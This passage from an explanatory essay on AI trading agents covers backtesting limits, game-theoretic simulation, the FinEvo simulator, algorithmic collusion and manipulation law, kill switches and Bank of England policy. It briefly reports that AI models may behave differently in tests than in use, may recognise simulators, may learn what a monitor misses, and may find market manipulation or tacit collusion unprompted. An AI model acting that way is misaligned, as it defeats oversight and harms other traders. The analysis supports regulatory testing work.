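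Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, reported in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. In November, St. Clair (2026) reported for Risk.net, in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an obvious interest in that forecast, but the Bank's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) gives a similar picture of the present. At its meeting on 19 November, the committee judged that the use of AI agents in systemically important functions still appeared limited.

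### What a backtest leaves out

A backtest runs a strategy on past prices and adds up what it would have earned. Recorded prices do not react to the strategy's trades, although developers can partly correct for this by subtracting the estimated cost of the trades' price impact.

Correcting for price impact does not show how other traders would respond. For the fund that sold two shares starting from a price of $10, a backtest with the right price impact would still predict the full $18. It would leave out the rival that sold first, because data from before the fund began trading this way could not include that rival's sale.

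Backtests also overstate the performance of strategies that developers pick from a long list. Traders often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the interest rate divided by the volatility of that return. If a developer tests 100 unrelated and worthless strategies on one year of data, the best will typically have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 2.5, which would be excellent if it were real. Language models add another difficulty because a model tested on 2022 prices may have been trained on text about what happened that year.

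A trial with a small amount of real money avoids the last two problems. But rivals have no reason to adapt to a program that trades a hundred shares a day, so the trial is little help in predicting what will happen when it trades a million.

### Testing against other programs

A simulator with other active traders can show some of these reactions. The difficulty is deciding which other traders to include, since a program may do well against one set of rivals and badly against another. Empirical game-theoretic analysis, which Wah and Wellman used to compare market rules, deals with this in steps:

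1. Choose a few trading programs.
2. Simulate every combination of them many times.
3. Average each program's profit in each combination and enter it in a payoff table.
4. Find the Nash equilibria of the table.
5. Train a new program to beat the ones that firms use in equilibrium. If it succeeds, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Suppose two firms can each run an old program or a new one. The simulations give these average profits for one firm, in thousands of dollars a day:

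| | Rival runs the old program | Rival runs the new program |
|---|---|---|
| Run the old program | 10 | 8 |
| Run the new program | 14 | 2 |

A backtest on prices from before the new program existed covers only the left-hand column, where switching raises profit from 10 to 14. If both firms switch, each earns 2. In two of the three equilibria, one firm runs the old program and the other runs the new one. In the third, each firm runs the new program with probability 40% and earns 9.2 on average, less than the 10 that both earned before it existed. If step 5 produces a third program that earns 11 against this mixture, the researchers add it and simulate three more pairings.

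The method soon needs a lot of computation. If a day's profit has a standard deviation of 50, each cell needs about 20,000 simulated days for a difference of 1 between two cells to be twice its standard error. Ten firms choosing among twenty programs can form about 20 million different combinations, so researchers have to simulate a sample of them or group the firms.

An equilibrium in the table means only that no firm gains by switching to another program *in the table*. Training a challenger helps to check for better programs outside it, but a challenger that fails may have learned badly, as the agents of Gufler and colleagues did. The averages also don't show how the programs earned their profits. Two programs that each earn 10 might be trading well or punishing each other's deviations, and to tell which, a tester has to force one to deviate, as Dou and colleagues did. The results also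 depend on the simulator. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues reversed one of Wah and Wellman's conclusions by changing how investors chose between exchanges.

### Letting the population change

Firms abandon programs that lose money and copy ones that succeed, so a program's rivals change over time. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinEvo*, built a simulator around this process. Their market contains 20 types of trader, including simple rules, neural networks that forecast prices, reinforcement learners and language-model agents that read the news. Each type's share of the population changes by roughly

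β · share · (V − V̄) + μ · (m − share) + noise

V is the type's estimated long-run value, V̄ is the population's average, and m is a target share drawn at random. The first term, selection, makes successful types grow. The second, innovation, represents imitation and experimentation. If a type has 10% of the population, V − V̄ is 0.5, β is 0.2, μ is 0.1 and m is 5%, selection adds one percentage point to its share and innovation removes half a point.

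The researchers ran each setting 128 times, and the winners depended on the conditions. The population spread out over more types of agent after very good news and became concentrated in language-model agents after very bad news. Language-model agents also ranked well over long simulated rises and falls in the market. But in a simulation of 7 July 2025, two forecasting networks did best, while FinCon and ReAct, both language-model agents, each lost about two-thirds of their money.

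Some of these results reflect the simulator more than real markets. In that single day, the best type gained 674% and most types lost more than half their money, which doesn't happen on an ordinary trading day. Zou and colleagues report that FinEvo keeps more variety among traders than two older simulators do. But much of that variety is built in, because innovation pulls the population towards a random mix regardless of profits. When they removed innovation, the largest type's average share rose from 34% to 53%.

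FinEvo produces more of the extreme price movements seen in real markets than the older simulators do. This is a weak test of realism, because many different mechanisms can produce such movements. The simulator is more useful for showing a developer that a program's ranking depends on which other programs are in the market than for predicting the program's profit.

Every simulated test also assumes that a program will behave the same way outside the test. Goldstein's argument that algorithms cannot tell an experiment from a market may not extend to language models. Breeden points to evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in use. A language model that reads a description of its situation could well recognise a simulator, just as the models in Anand and colleagues' study recognised a textbook game.

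### Collusion without an agreement

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts require evidence of an agreement, and the Supreme Court noted in 1993 that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful. European Union law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation without making a full agreement, but it lets a firm adapt intelligently to what its rivals do if the firms have no contact that replaces competition. Britain's Competition Act of 1998 follows the EU model.

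Two firms would therefore probably not break any of these laws if their Q-learning agents learned to punish each other through prices, as long as the firms neither communicated nor intended the result. Human conspirators are easier to catch. For example, the US Justice Department had recordings of the Nasdaq dealers' telephone calls when it investigated them for avoiding odd eighths.

The legal position changes if competitors knowingly let the same supplier make their decisions. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords, and alleged that the landlords shared private data through it. Funds that gave their order data to a common trading program might face a similar case, but funds that only bought the same language model and gave it public news probably would not.

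### Manipulation without intent

A learning agent might also discover that it can profit by misleading other traders. In 2020 Takanobu Mizuta had an algorithm search for profitable strategies in a simulated market, and it found manipulation without being instructed to look for it. An agent can learn to manipulate a market only if the market it trains in reacts to its trades.

American law makes the owner of such an agent hard to prosecute. The ban on spoofing in futures markets covers orders that a trader places intending to cancel. The main rule against manipulating share prices through trades requires that the trader meant to induce others to buy or sell, and the general ban on securities fraud requires intent or, in most courts, recklessness.

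The first criminal conviction for spoofing, in 2015, shows how prosecutors usually prove intent. Michael Coscia had paid a programmer to build his trading software, and the programmer testified that Coscia wanted some of its orders to act as decoys. If Coscia had instead told a learning agent to maximise profit, and it had found the same trick, prosecutors would have had no request for decoys to present as evidence. They might still argue recklessness if the owner saw the pattern and left the agent running.

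Liability under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, depends more on effects. An order can count as manipulation if it gives a misleading signal about supply or demand, or secures an abnormal or artificial price, and the rules explicitly cover algorithmic trading. Regulators can impose a fine without proving intent, although intent matters for criminal charges. A firm can defend itself by showing that it had a legitimate reason and followed accepted market practice.

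This approach fits some learned behaviour better than others. The planning agents that pushed a price above its value and sold to trend followers might well have secured an artificial price. The approach is harder to apply to speculators that trade too cautiously, because they leave the price closer to where it started and a small order is hard to describe as a misleading signal.

### Duties to test programs and to stop them

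A firm can break rules about trading controls without meaning any harm, so regulators do not have to prove intent to enforce them. The EU has the most detailed rules of this kind, and Britain inherited them. They require a firm to test a trading algorithm away from the live market before using it, and to check that it will not contribute to disorderly trading and will keep working under stress. The firm must also monitor its orders in real time and have a kill function, which cancels all its outstanding orders at once.

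These tests mainly check for faults and overload. In one, the firm's systems must handle twice the busiest message traffic of the past six months. Both speculators in Dou and colleagues' market would have passed such tests, since each worked as designed and sent a modest number of orders.

Learning also makes it unclear when a program must be tested again. The rules require new testing before a "substantial update", but a Q-learner updates its table after every trade. A firm can solve this by freezing the program while it trades and testing each new version before release. The program then cannot adapt until the next release, which is a disadvantage in a market where rivals keep adapting.

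American rules place more responsibility on brokers. Since 2010, the SEC has required brokers with direct access to exchanges to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like errors. The futures regulator proposed detailed testing requirements for algorithmic traders in 2015 but withdrew them in 2020 and adopted broader principles for exchanges instead.

A trading program can be difficult to stop, as Knight Capital, a large American market maker, found in August 2012. It installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and the eighth began running an old function by mistake. Over 45 minutes the firm sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212, and it lost more than $460 million. Staff first tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which spread the fault to them. A kill function would have helped only if someone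 had used it before diagnosing the problem.

The chief data officer of Britain's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said it would use its existing rules to hold bosses personally responsible for wrongdoing by AI agents (The Star, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). Hall similarly argues that a trading manager who chooses a complex program over a simple one is responsible for whatever results from the difference, even if a simplified explanation of the complex program suggested it was safe.

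### What the Bank of England wants to find out

Hall's 2024 speech describes two imaginary trading agents. "Val" looks for assets whose price differs from their value. As programs like Val outperform people, they attract more money, and Hall fears that the market will then cope badly with surprises, even though prices will be more efficient. "Flo" predicts what other traders will do, as De Long's speculators do. Flo could learn that turmoil is profitable and start to amplify shocks, and this might not show in its behaviour on an ordinary day.

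Hall therefore wants firms to test such agents in markets with other agents, and to search for scenarios that trigger harmful behaviour. Firms would repeat the tests, because an agent can forget what it learned or change in response to others. They could also train agents on the regulator's rule book. Hall adds that tests should check whether an agent follows the rules for their own sake or only avoids getting caught. This matters particularly for reinforcement learning, because if training penalises manipulation only when a monitor detects it, an agent can avoid the penalty by learning what the monitor misses.

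The Bank has so far treated this as a future risk. Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reports that Hall told members of Parliament that the use of AI in markets posed no systemic risk at the time. A parliamentary committee later accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. Breeden wrote in reply that the Bank was already running simulations and that tests would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

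One such effort is *Project Logos* (2026), a joint project of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It has language models manage simulated investment portfolios and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules. This comparison is a good choice because shared risk rules caused more market-wide selling than shared models did in Kohli's simulations. However, the project's stated aims concern correlated decisions, and studying portfolio choices may reveal little about whether agents would learn to punish one another.

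*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall warned again in November 2026 that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. In its record from the same month, the Financial Policy Committee tells firms to test and monitor whether agents' actions match their objectives instead of assuming that they do. It also warns that agents can together destabilise a market even when each does what its owner intended. No single firm's tests would reveal this, so the committee wants an assessment of whether system-wide safeguards are adequate.

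Breeden suggests that safeguards might include building public policy goals into the agents' objectives. An agent that accepts a smaller profit to keep the market stable would lose business to one that does not, so this would probably work only if every firm had to do it. Breeden also doubts that a person can approve every action an agent takes, so supervision would have to rely more on automatic limits.

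### Changing the rule on collusion

Goldstein argues that the rule on collusion should change, because investigators who look for communication or an agreement will find neither when programs learn to collude by themselves. The alternative is to judge the programs by their behavior.

In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that the law prohibit product-pricing algorithms that reward rivals for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting prices. Investigators can test a program for this by feeding it different prices and watching its response, whereas they can't directly observe what a manager is thinking. A regulator with copies of two trading programs could repeat the tests that Dou and colleagues ran on their speculators.

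The traditional objection to banning tacit collusion, that no court can order a firm to ignore its rivals, is weaker for software. When Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from what their agents observed, collusion at low noise disappeared. A regulator could order a similar change, but traders use past prices for many legitimate reasons, so the order could also make a program worse at trading.

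A ban on punishment would not cover much of what learning agents do. Neither the high-noise speculators nor Colliard's market makers punished anyone, so a rule that covered them would have to address outcomes, such as profits or spreads above the competitive level.

Such a rule could penalise ordinary caution. In the earlier example of a share worth $112, two competing traders buy 40 shares each, while members of a cartel buy 30 each. If both competing traders dislike risk, and each treats an order of *x* shares as carrying an extra cost of 0.05*x*² dollars, each does best to buy exactly 30, without colluding or making a mistake. The learning bias of Dou and colleagues' agents can take the same form as this extra cost, so a regulator who saw only the orders could not tell an agent with that bias from a risk-averse fund. Wide spreads and the traces that Colliard and colleagues found in quotes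 can also have innocent causes.

A regulator could tell these cases apart by examining the program, since a preference for safety would usually appear in its stated objective. The regulator would need access to the software, someone able to test it, and a way to know which trades came from learning agents. EU firms already have to record which algorithm made a trading decision, but the identifier does not show whether the algorithm learns.

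### Stopping the whole market

Breeden also raises the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. American stock markets already have circuit breakers, which pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, pause it again at 13%, and close the markets for the day at 20%. A large enough fall triggers these breakers whatever its cause, but a switch for faulty AI would need a person or program to decide that AI was at fault.

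The evidence on halts is mixed. During the 2010 flash crash, a five-second pause was enough for futures prices to begin recovering. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. The breaker closed the market twice in the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the mechanism. Many observers blamed investors who rushed to sell before a halt could trap them. This resembles a run on a fund, because each sale brings the halt closer and gives others more reason to sell. Learning agents that had experienced a few halts in training could also learn to sell ahead of them.

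A halt that applied only to learning agents would avoid closing the market, but it might remove buyers as well as sellers. If some of the agents were market makers, their quotes would vanish while other traders were still trying to sell. A fund that had bought shares and was about to sell futures against them would be left holding the shares unhedged.

Stopping trades would also do harm if they were moving the price to its correct level. A sudden fall may be caused by a fault or by well-informed traders responding correctly to bad news. The steepest fall in the flash crash lasted four and a half minutes, but regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the crash.
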